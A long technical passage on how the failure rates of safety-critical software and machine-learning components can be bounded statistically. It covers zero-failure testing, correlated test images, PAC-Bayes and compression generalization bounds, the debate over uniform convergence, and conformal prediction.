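At ten inputs per second, a limit of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight becomes $2.78\times10^{-15}$ per input. Raising the input rate lowers the limit per input by the same factor, so the required hours of testing stay the same.

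### The case against proving one in a billion by testing

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to one failure in $10^{10}$ hours. At that rate, a single unit on a test bench would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and ten thousand units would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. To support the target with 95% confidence, the ten thousand units would have to run for 342 years without a failure. Butler and Finelli point out that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows more than ten on test.

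They consider two ways around the problem. One is to test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, the wait for a first failure drops to 1.3 years. They reject this for flight control because it handles at least ten inputs per second, and add that someone has to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

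A learned component that has to work twice per flight looks more like their slow system, since a computer can replay 15,000 recorded sign encounters in minutes. But the recordings still have to be collected, and they must be independent and correctly labelled. If the missing warning were catastrophic, the limit per sign would be $2\times10^{-10}$ and the test would need 15 billion encounters, or 7.5 billion flights.

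The other way to reduce the number of test samples needed is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system acts on the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together on about $3\times10^{-12}$ of runs, or about $10^{-8}$ times per hour at one run per second. If they don't fail independently, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to about $10^{-2}$ per hour. The twelve-image vote in the braking system has the same problem.

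Testing cannot establish whether versions fail independently at such low failure rates. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur at a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, hundreds of times the rate that independence implies. A hundred-year test would still have a more than 90% chance of showing no joint failures. Knight and Leveson were able to measure joint failures in an experiment. They had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted.

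Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. They start from an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate. If the program has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$P(T>t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of completing 1,000 more and a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing a million. An observer can give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours only after seeing it run for a billion without a failure. Someone with earlier reasons for confidence could start from a better position, but would need evidence for those reasons.

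Other writers have read this as a fixed limit, often $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ per demand. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at the article, Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading. They call it absurd to claim the same limit for every system, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They also noticed that targets had moved in the wrong direction by becoming stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had to fail on no more than one demand in ten million, and that of a proposed successor on no more than one in a billion.

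Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which designers can never claim a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software, so they have to add separate protection. IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems in general industry, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The British rule is easier to defend because it limits the claim to what a test can support.

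### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

Driverless cars offer the largest practical trial of this arithmetic. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the research institute RAND how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do at least as well. They used the binomial method with a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The zero-failure bound gives

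$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles},$$

which is the distance in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is no worse, would take about 96 fatal crashes, or some 9 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not possibly drive such distances before putting the cars on sale.

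Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered the shorter distance, 275 million miles, with paying passengers on board. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). At that rate, about four million miles a week, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

Mileage alone doesn't complete the proof, because the bound requires 275 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. The calculation also assumes a fixed system in fixed conditions, as Strigini points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers. A fleet that receives new software along the way is a series of systems, each with fewer miles. Waymo's safety figures come from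 five metropolitan areas, while the benchmark of one death per 100 million miles covers every kind of road in the country.

The evidence is much stronger for outcomes that occur more often. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, an 82% reduction. That works out to about 185 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,030. A count of 185 has a random error of around 15% at 95% confidence, far too little to explain the difference. The remaining doubt is about how Waymo chose its human benchmark.

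Even complete success would leave the cars well short of an aviation target. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about $2.7\times10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, roughly 270 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

### Correlated images

These sample sizes are all numbers of independent trials, whereas the size of a test set is usually given as a number of images. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway detector that the company Xwing developed for autonomous cargo flights. The detector's test set contains 3,488 real images, but they all come from nine flights.

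Survey statisticians have a formula for such clusters. If each flight supplies $m$ images and the results on two images from the same flight have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is about 388. If $\rho$ is 0, the images can be treated as independent. If $\rho$ is 1, every image from a flight gives the same result and the test has only nine trials. The table shows the upper limit on a detector's failure probability if it handled all 3,488 images correctly.

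| Correlation within a flight | Effective sample size | Upper limit on $p$, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,488 | 0.09% |
| 0.01 | 717 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15% |
| 1 | 9 | 28% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice, yet it reduces the effective sample size by four fifths. A test without failures also gives no estimate of $\rho$, because all the results are identical. The formula describes the variance of an average, so using $n_{\text{eff}}$ in the zero-failure bound gives an approximation, not a guarantee. It is safer to count flights, or another larger unit that the assessor can defend as independent, and to record a failure if the component fails at any point in that unit.

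Durand and colleagues estimate the failure probability by searching simulated landing conditions for failures, rather than relying on a count of test images. They require a probability of at most $10^{-4}$ per approach, and testing that directly would take 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline flew more than 400 flights a week, so with a camera on every aircraft it could have recorded that many approaches in about 75 weeks. The same pilots, airports and weather systems would recur, however, so the number of independent trials would be somewhat lower.

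### Choosing a model on the test set

Suppose a team has twenty candidate detectors, each with a failure probability of exactly $10^{-3}$, and tests them all on the same 2,995 independent images. Each detector has a 5% chance of making no errors. If the detectors fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one makes no errors is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the team submits the best performer and reports only its result, the test has 36% confidence instead of 95%.

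If the team fixed the candidates before looking at the test data, the remedy is to use the union bound, which replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/20$ and raises the sample size from $3/p$ to $6/p$. For a thousand candidates, the sample size is only $9.9/p$. The team must count every model it tried, including the ones it abandoned.

Developers usually test a model, learn something, and build the next one in response, so later candidates depend on the test data. Durand and colleagues limit this dependence by giving the test set to a separate certification team. Developers hand over a model and receive the evaluation results. They may not train on the images the model got wrong, but the certification team may describe the failures in general terms.

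The more information such a description gives the developers, the more test images are needed. If the certification team answers only "pass" or "fail", and the developers stop at the first pass, twenty rounds need no more images than twenty candidates fixed in advance. The developers hear only "fail" until the first pass, so the test data can't influence the design in any other way. Suppose instead that after each failure the certification team picks one of ten descriptions, such as "mostly at dusk". The twentieth model could then be any of $10^{19}$, depending on the earlier answers. The union bound has to cover all of them, so the sample size grows to $47/p$, nearly eight times as many images as with plain verdicts.

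Fresh test data for each round would remove the dependence, but each round would still give a bad model another chance to pass. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose a loop in which developers train a model, compute an upper limit on its error, and go back for more training data until the limit is low enough. They admit that the procedure uses statistics only heuristically. If each round has a 5% chance of passing a bad model, a team that keeps going will eventually pass one. To keep the total risk at 5%, the team must divide that 5% among the rounds in advance.

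### Wrong labels

A test compares the model's answers with labels, and people make mistakes when they label images. A wrong label can make a correct answer look like a failure, but an engineer can recheck each apparent failure and correct the record. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a test of 300,000 images would produce about 300 such cases, which is a few days' work.

The dangerous mistake is the opposite one, where the model misses a sign and the annotator missed it too. The test then records a success and nobody looks again. With $\eta$ for the share of labels that are wrong, a clean test of $n$ images supports only

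$$p\le\frac{3}{n}+\eta,$$

because in the worst case every wrong label hides a failure. With $\eta=10^{-3}$, even a billion images cannot bring the limit below $10^{-3}$.

Some signs, such as one half covered in snow, are hard for both annotators and models, so their errors are not independent. If they were, annotators would miss only one in a thousand of the signs that the model misses, and the effect on the test would be negligible. If annotators miss half of those signs, the test has to be twice as long, and if they miss nine tenths, it has to be ten times as long. An assessor who wants to rely on a figure better than the worst case has to find out how often annotators and the model miss the same signs.

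The same arithmetic applies to checking the labels. Durand and colleagues had outside firms label their runway images and inspected a random sample from each batch. A sample of 300 labels with no mistakes shows an error rate of at most 1%. To show that at most one label in 100,000 is wrong, a second annotator would have to check 300,000 labels without finding an error, and would have to be able to catch the mistakes that the first one tends to make.

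A simulator avoids the problem because the program that draws the sign also sets its position. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the strength of a claim was then limited by how far anyone could trust the test equipment and the oracle, the mechanism that decides whether an answer is right. A simulated runway also has to resemble a real one.

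### Repairs after a failure

A component that is repaired after failing a test is a different component, so its test record starts again from zero. Kaindl and Kramer note that the IEC 61508 annex on estimating failure probabilities from past use applies only if the software has not changed at all.

Littlewood and Strigini defend the rule even for a repair to one line of a long program, because the repair may introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse that fault could be than the old one. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure. The case for starting again is stronger for a neural network, because retraining on a few difficult images can change all its parameters and therefore its answers to unrelated images.

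A team should run the new network on all the old test images, since this is quick and a new failure would be informative. A clean result is much less informative, because the previous network had already passed every image but one, and if the developers added that image to the training data, passing it now shows only that the new network learned the example. For a new 95% bound, the team needs a new, full-size test set.

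Engineers have also tried to predict reliability from the failures themselves, using reliability growth models. These fit a curve to the times between successive failures and predict the failure rate after the latest repair. Littlewood and Strigini show one applied to a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 hours (assuming running time was measured in hours), and the program had run for 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 hours, but the program had run for 70 times that long. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

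Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a curve to the aviation target, using a small program from an earlier experiment. The program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six measurements as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, that probability would reach $2.78\times10^{-15}$ after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

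## Bounds computed from the training data

A held-out test requires setting aside labelled images that could have improved the model. With a generalization bound, developers can train on every image they have, but for large networks the margin the bound adds to the training error has usually been many times larger than the training error itself.

### Why the training error is too low

Training adjusts a network's weights until it makes few mistakes on the training images, so part of its score is luck, as it is for the best of twenty detectors in a test. The correction is also the same. If a team lists $M$ possible models before it sees the data, and training picks one that makes no errors on $n$ independent examples, the union bound gives

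$$p\le\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The numerator is small when there are few candidate models. But a network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, could end up as any of $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ models, and the logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With 60,000 training examples, the formula gives a vacuous limit of 370 on the failure probability. A limit of $10^{-3}$ would require 22 billion examples with this formula, but only 3,000 with a held-out test.

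### The VC bound

Many settings of the weights give identical answers on a particular set of images, so in 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the different ways a family of models can label the data instead of counting the models. The VC dimension, named after them, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three, because lines can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen.

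EASA prints a bound of this type as its example of how an applicant might meet the requirement for generalization bounds. With $G$ for the gap between training error and error in operation, and $d$ for the VC dimension, it is

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For a VC dimension of one million and a gap of 1%, the fraction under the root must fall to $10^{-4}$. The $\ln(1/\delta)$ term is negligible. At 124,000 examples per unit of VC dimension, the logarithm is 12.4, and dividing it by 124,000 gives $10^{-4}$. The applicant therefore needs about $1.2\times10^{11}$ training examples, which a camera taking ten images per second would need almost 400 years to record. A held-out test would measure the error to within one percentage point using about 18,000 images, even with Hoeffding's inequality.

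A VC dimension of one million is also low for a neural network. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) calculated an upper limit of 26 million on the VC dimension of small networks with fewer than 500,000 weights. They point out that the VC dimension is usually at least as large as the number of weights, so bounds based on it stay vacuous until the training examples outnumber the weights.

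One of their experiments shows why such a bound has to be loose. They trained a network to tell whether handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, are below five. It misclassified 0.1% of the training images and 1.8% of new ones. They then trained the same kind of network on the same images with random labels. It misclassified 0.7% of the training images and 50.8% of new ones, no better than chance. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training error gives nearly the same value for both networks, so it has to be about 50% for the first to be valid for the second. A tighter bound has to use something that differs between the two trained networks.

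### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") use the distance between what the developers assumed before training and what training produced. The developers first choose a prior $P$, a probability distribution over all possible weights, without looking at the data. They might centre it on the random weights from which training will start. A poor choice of prior makes the bound looser but never invalid.

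After training, they choose a second distribution $Q$, the posterior, usually by adding random noise to the trained weights. The bound covers a randomised model that draws new weights from $Q$ for every prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\int q(w)\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\,dw,$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the densities of the two distributions at the weights $w$. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over $M$ models and the posterior consists of just one of them, the divergence is $\ln M$, the same as in the union bound. If half of the $M$ models are equally good and the posterior covers them all, the divergence is only $\ln 2$. A trained network therefore gets a better bound if it still works after someone shakes its weights a little. Dziugaite and Roy's hypothesis was that ordinary training finds good solutions precisely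 where many neighbouring ones are nearly as good.

The theorem they use limits the difference between the randomised model's training error $\hat p$ and its true error $p$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, it holds for every posterior at once that

$$\hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{p}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

The left side is also a divergence, between two coins that come up heads with probabilities $\hat p$ and $p$. A computer finds the bound by searching for the largest $p$ that satisfies the inequality. If the training error is zero, the left side is almost exactly $p$, so the bound is close to the right side. If the training error is larger, the bound grows with the square root of the right side.

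For one of Dziugaite and Roy's networks, with 471,000 weights and 55,000 training images, the divergence was 5,144. The right side of the inequality is then about 0.094, including a small correction for tuning the width of the prior. The randomised network's training error was 2.8%, and the largest $p$ that satisfies the inequality is 16.1%, which is the bound on its true error. The network's error on new images was about 3.4%. At this divergence, even a network with no training errors would have had a bound of 9%. For the network trained on random labels, the divergence was 39 times as large and the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

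### Compression bounds

A short description of the network can be used instead of the noise. At most $2^b$ networks can have files of $b$ bits, so if a developer compresses a trained network to that length, the divergence is roughly $b\ln 2$. The bound then applies to the compressed network, including any errors from compression.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used this approach, and *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) compares that method with its own. On MNIST, the 2018 method compressed a network to 6.23 kilobytes and obtained a bound of 46%. That file has about 50,000 bits, which gives a divergence of 35,000. With 60,000 images, this divergence alone gives a bound of 44%. The 2022 method trained the network within a small set of directions, reduced the file to 0.38 kilobytes and lowered the bound to 11.55%.

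On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the same method reduced the file from 358 to 46.3 kilobytes but lowered the bound only from 96.5% to 94.1%. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound shows that the network learned something, but it would be of no use in a safety assessment.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) also used compression, and its bounds were the first non-vacuous ones for such models. The method combines LoRA, which restricts each weight update to a low-rank matrix, with the same reduction to a few directions. LoRA alone gave a vacuous bound on top-1 error, the share of cases in which the model's top-ranked next token is wrong.

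### How close the bounds come to the true error

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound directly. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, a preprint from October 2026, replaces the usual allowance for the weights with one that doesn't grow with the number of weights. The table compares both papers' results on MNIST with those of Dziugaite and Roy, whose task had two classes instead of ten.

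| Work | Model | Bound | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | 471,000 weights | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Dziugaite and Roy | 2.4 million weights | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Convolutional, prior centred on random weights | 21.65% | 5.13% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Convolutional, prior learned from data | 1.55% | 1.04% |
| *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* | Deep convolutional, up to 4.2 million weights | 8.8–9.4% | 0.8–1.0% |

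The 2026 preprint compares its result with classical bounds that exceed 100% once a network has about 100,000 weights. This comparison is weak because Dziugaite and Roy proved a bound of 22.3% for 2.4 million weights in 2017. The preprint's bounds are also almost six times higher than the best one from 2020.

The 1.55% bound is much closer to the true error than anything else in the table because its prior was learned from data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a first network on part of the data, centred the prior on it, and computed the bound from the rest. The divergence was then only about 0.0001 per example. The first network had an error of 1.04% on the test images, the same as the final randomised model, so the second stage of training had changed almost nothing. The certificate is therefore, in effect, a held-out test of the first network. An ordinary test gives a slightly tighter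 bound, since 104 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images give an upper limit of 1.22% with 95% confidence.

Optimising for a tight bound can also increase the model's error. Giving the divergence less weight in training reduced the error of the convolutional network with the random prior from 5.1% to 3.1%, but raised its certificate from 21.7% to 28.2%.

### The limit that better theory cannot remove

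In the best possible case, the model makes no training errors and the divergence is zero. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, Dziugaite and Roy's inequality still gives a bound of $2.3\times10^{-4}$. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use an improvement by Maurer from 2004, which replaces $n/\delta$ with $2\sqrt n/\delta$ and divides by $n$:

$$\frac{\ln(2\sqrt{60{,}000}/0.05)}{60{,}000}=\frac{9.19}{60{,}000}\approx1.5\times10^{-4}.$$

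A held-out test with 60,000 examples and no failures bounds the failure rate at $3.00/60{,}000$, or $5\times10^{-5}$, a third of the bound at zero divergence. Zero divergence means that the posterior equals the prior, so the model has learned nothing from these examples and they could have served as a test set.

The 9.19 in the numerator is the sum of $\ln(1/\delta)$, which is 3.00, and 6.19 from the form of the theorem. Better theory might remove the 6.19 and reduce the divergence, but it cannot remove the 3.00.

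To see why, imagine two airports that are identical except that snow never covers a sign at the first, while half-covered signs appear in a share $p$ of the images at the second. A detector trained only on clear signs misses all the half-covered ones. If a team draws $n$ training images at the second airport, the probability that none shows a half-covered sign is $(1-p)^n$. In that case the team has data it could have collected at the first airport, so it trains the same detector and computes the same bound. That bound is wrong if it is below $p$. A method with 95% confidence may be wrong at most 5% of the time, so it cannot routinely give a bound below the $p$ at which $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which is about $3/n$. To justify a lower bound, the team needs something other than the examples, such as a reason to believe that snow never covers the signs.

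The next table applies this to the targets. Both bounds assume zero training error, and the last column also assumes that the divergence stays at Dziugaite and Roy's value of 5,144 as the team adds data.

| Target | Held-out test, no failures | PAC-Bayes, divergence 0 | PAC-Bayes, divergence 5,144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 8,200 | 5.2 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 1.1 million | 520 million |
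| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 130 million | 52 billion |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 15 billion | 5.2 trillion |

The experiments so far haven't produced a bound close to the first row. Their digit classifiers misclassify about 1% or more of new images, and a valid bound can't be lower than the true error rate.

### The objection to uniform convergence

More training data may not tighten an applicant's loose bound. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on MNIST sets of different sizes, updating the weights after each image, and computed two published bounds that depend on the size of the weights. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to roughly a third, but the bounds became almost five times larger. Training on more images moved the weights further from their starting point, which raised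 the bounds by more than the larger $n$ lowered them. The bounds scaled better with the amount of data when the networks updated their weights after larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind most generalization bounds. Such a bound limits the largest gap between true and measured error across all models in a class, not just the trained one, on all but a fraction $\delta$ of possible data sets.

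They constructed an example in which this must fail. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the signal and very many that contain only noise. After one step of gradient descent, a linear classifier's weights point along the signal plus the sum of all the noise in the training set. On a training example, the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct class, and the example's own noise adds about 32. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the weights and adds almost nothing, so the signal determines the prediction and the classifier is nearly always right.

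Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a data set that is just as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But the score for the correct class is then about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Uniform convergence has to cover this pairing of model and data, for which the gap between training and true error is nearly 100%, even though the model's true error is tiny. Considering only models that the algorithm would produce doesn't help, because the model and the data set are both typical. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units that had to separate two spheres of slightly different size.

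Their proof covers bounds that limit the gap in both directions, but they show that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in these examples. They leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. The later *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers another possible cause, that a network's margins are distorted only around its training images, but finds no strong evidence for it.

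Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that the technique can still work on a related model. They compare the trained model $h$ with a surrogate $s$ and split the expected gap into three parts. With $L$ for the true error and $\hat L$ for the error on the training data,

$$L(h)-\hat L(h)=[L(h)-L(s)]+[L(s)-\hat L(s)]+[\hat L(s)-\hat L(h)].$$

Only the middle part needs uniform convergence, so a well-chosen surrogate avoids the bad pairing. In linear regression, the surrogate is the model that the same algorithm would have produced from noise-free labels. This explains why the trained model generalizes, but an assessor could not compute the surrogate because nobody has those labels.

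*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) confirms that ordinary uniform convergence fails for a range of natural algorithms. As a narrower remedy, it considers only models with zero error on the data set in question, so a classifier that gets every altered example wrong no longer counts against the bound. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the result to all linear regression models that fit the data perfectly and have sufficiently small weights.

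These replies show that uniform convergence can still explain generalization in simple models, but they don't give an applicant a usable number for a deep network. The objection doesn't invalidate any correctly computed bound, so an assessor can still rely on a certificate of 1.55%. However, the assessor can't assume that a vacuous bound will become useful once the team has collected enough images.

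### The certified model and the installed model

Nagarajan and Kolter also note that the smallest bounds apply to networks that have been compressed, randomised or otherwise modified. They conjecture that these changes shrink the bounds by suppressing the fine detail that training picks up from individual examples. This is a practical problem for certification, because a bound on the modified network does not apply to the original.

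A compressed network is a fixed program, and the manufacturer can install it if it is accurate enough. A randomised network is harder to accept. It may give different answers for the same image, so engineers could not reproduce a failure by replaying the recording. It can also be less accurate. With the random prior, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' randomised network had an error of 5.1%, compared with 2.6% for the network at the centre of the posterior. The certificate covers only the randomised network, although a manufacturer would rather install the more accurate one.

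The manufacturer could draw one set of weights from the posterior and freeze it. The bound limits only the average error over all draws, so a particular draw may be worse. At most one draw in twenty can have an error above twenty times the average, but for a certificate of 1.55% that limit is 31%. A majority vote over the whole posterior has a lower limit, twice the average error, because at least half of the draws must be wrong whenever the vote is wrong. In practice the system would approximate the vote with many copies of the network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used 100, which may need too much computation for equipment on an aircraft.

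More recent work tries to certify the fixed network itself. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) describes two earlier methods. Than and Phan (2025) divide up the data in advance, while Bazinet and colleagues (2026) train a second model and measure how often it disagrees with the first. The paper's own method compares the network with a simple rule that classifies each input by its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. The certificate depends on how often the two agree, how stable the training is, and the error on held-out data. But a team with held-out data can test the network on them directly, without using the simple rule or assuming anything about stability.

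### Where training-data bounds are useful

These bounds are most attractive when data are scarce, because an approach like that of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which they call self-certified learning, can use all the data both to train the model and to certify it. They give up part of this advantage in their best result, because the data used to learn the prior cannot also be used to compute the certificate.

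The case for using these bounds to choose between models is stronger, because the bound only has to rank the candidates correctly. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 versions of a network on a tenth of the MNIST training data, with different learning rates and other settings. Versions with lower certificates generally had lower test errors, so the team used the certificate to tune its later networks without setting aside any images for that purpose. A team can compare any number of posteriors using one prior without loosening the bound. Using 600 different priors would add only $\ln 600$, or 6.4, to the numerator. A team should first check that its measure ranks models correctly, given the warning from Galibert and colleagues about measures based on the size of the weights.

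The same mathematics applies to a controller, such as one that steers a drone between obstacles. Each example is a complete flight through a randomly drawn environment, and the error is the share of flights that end in a collision. New environments can be expensive to build, so a team may want to train and certify the controller on the same ones. Suppose a controller trained on 1,000 environments crashes in 2% of them, and the divergence is 20, which is plausible only for a controller with few adjustable parameters. Maurer's version of the bound then limits the crash rate to 7.1% with 95% confidence.

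If the team instead trained on 500 environments and tested on the other 500, a crash rate of 2% in the test would give a limit of 3.4%. The bound from the training data is better only if training on half the environments raises the controller's crash rate above about 5%.

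## Conformal prediction and what its guarantee covers

A held-out test and a generalization bound both give an upper limit on the error rate a model already has. With conformal prediction, the team chooses an error rate first, then widens the model's answers until they leave out the truth no more often than that. The method works for any model, though a poor one gets wide answers, and a few hundred labelled examples can be enough. The chosen rate differs from the failure probability $p$ because it is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, and because it counts answers that leave out the truth, which may not be the ones that endanger the aircraft.

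### Building a conformal predictor

Suppose the braking system has a second network, which estimates the distance to a No Entry sign. The team wants to turn each estimate into an interval that contains the true distance 99% of the time, so the permitted miss rate $\alpha$ is 1%. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, called split conformal prediction because it keeps the training and calibration data separate.

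The team trains the network and freezes it. It then collects a calibration set of 999 labelled images, each from a separate encounter, and gives each image a score that is large when the network's answer is far from the truth. The obvious score here is the absolute error in metres. The team sorts the $n=999$ scores from smallest to largest and picks the one at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 1000\times0.99\rceil=990 .$$

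If the 990th smallest error is 3.2 metres, the threshold is 3.2 metres. When the network later estimates a distance of 60 metres, the system reports an interval from 56.8 to 63.2 metres.

For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true class. If the threshold is 0.97, the prediction set contains every class to which the network assigns a probability of at least 3%. The set might contain only "No Entry" for a clear image, and both "No Entry" and "no sign" for a snowy one.

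### The ranking argument

The proof that this works is short. Put the score of a new image together with the 999 calibration scores. If all 1,000 are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any position in the ranking. The interval misses the true distance only if the new score is larger than the 990th smallest calibration score, which means that it is among the ten largest of the thousand. The chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, with $s_{(k)}$ for the threshold,

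$$\Pr\big(s_{\text{new}}\le s_{(k)}\big)\ge\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha .$$

If the scores have a continuous distribution, so that ties don't occur, the coverage is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, which is hardly more than the team asked for.

The argument holds however good or bad the network is. The team only has to keep the calibration images out of training, because the network would make smaller errors on images it had learned from, and a new image would then rank too high. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, using a system that warns when a robot is about to fail to pick up an object. When they replaced the model's score with random numbers, the share of failed grasps without a warning stayed within its limit, but the system also warned before 90% to 95% of successful grasps. With the real score and a limit of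 5%, it warned before 11% of them.

A variant called full conformal prediction needs no separate calibration set, but it requires retraining the model for every possible answer to every new input, which is impractical for a large network.

Conformal risk control extends the ranking argument to errors of different sizes. A box that cuts off a tenth of a runway is less serious than one that cuts off half, so the team can define a loss $L$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of the runway outside the box. It also needs a setting $\lambda$, such as the margin added around the box, that never increases the loss when the team raises it. The team then chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

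$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

The extra 1 in the numerator accounts for the new image, whose loss could be as high as 1. With 999 calibration images and a limit of 1%, the calibration losses can total at most 9. If every loss is 0 or 1, that means at most nine misses, which matches the nine scores above the 990th in the distance example.

### The smallest miss rate a calibration set allows

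For a miss rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the 999th score, which is the largest. A miss rate of 0.09% requires a 1,000th score, but there are only 999, so the threshold is infinite. The interval is then useless because it contains every possible distance.

A calibration set of $n$ points can therefore support a miss rate of $1/(n+1)$ at best, so a miss rate of $10^{-9}$ requires 999,999,999 calibration points. Conformal risk control has the same limit because of the extra 1 in its numerator.

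Luo and colleagues prove a related limit for warning systems. Suppose a system learns from $T$ dangerous examples, uses only the order of their scores, and guarantees to miss at most a share $\varepsilon$ of dangerous situations, whatever the distribution. It must then give false alarms in at least a share $1-(T+1)\varepsilon$ of safe situations. With 24 dangerous examples and a permitted miss rate of 2%, this minimum is 50%. With 50 examples and a permitted miss rate of $10^{-5}$, it is 99.95%. Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit also holds for all systems that use more than the order of the scores.

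### An average over calibration sets

The 1% miss rate in the distance example is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new image. The manufacturer draws only one calibration set and installs the resulting threshold. That threshold has its own miss rate, which depends on whether the calibration images happened to be easy or hard.

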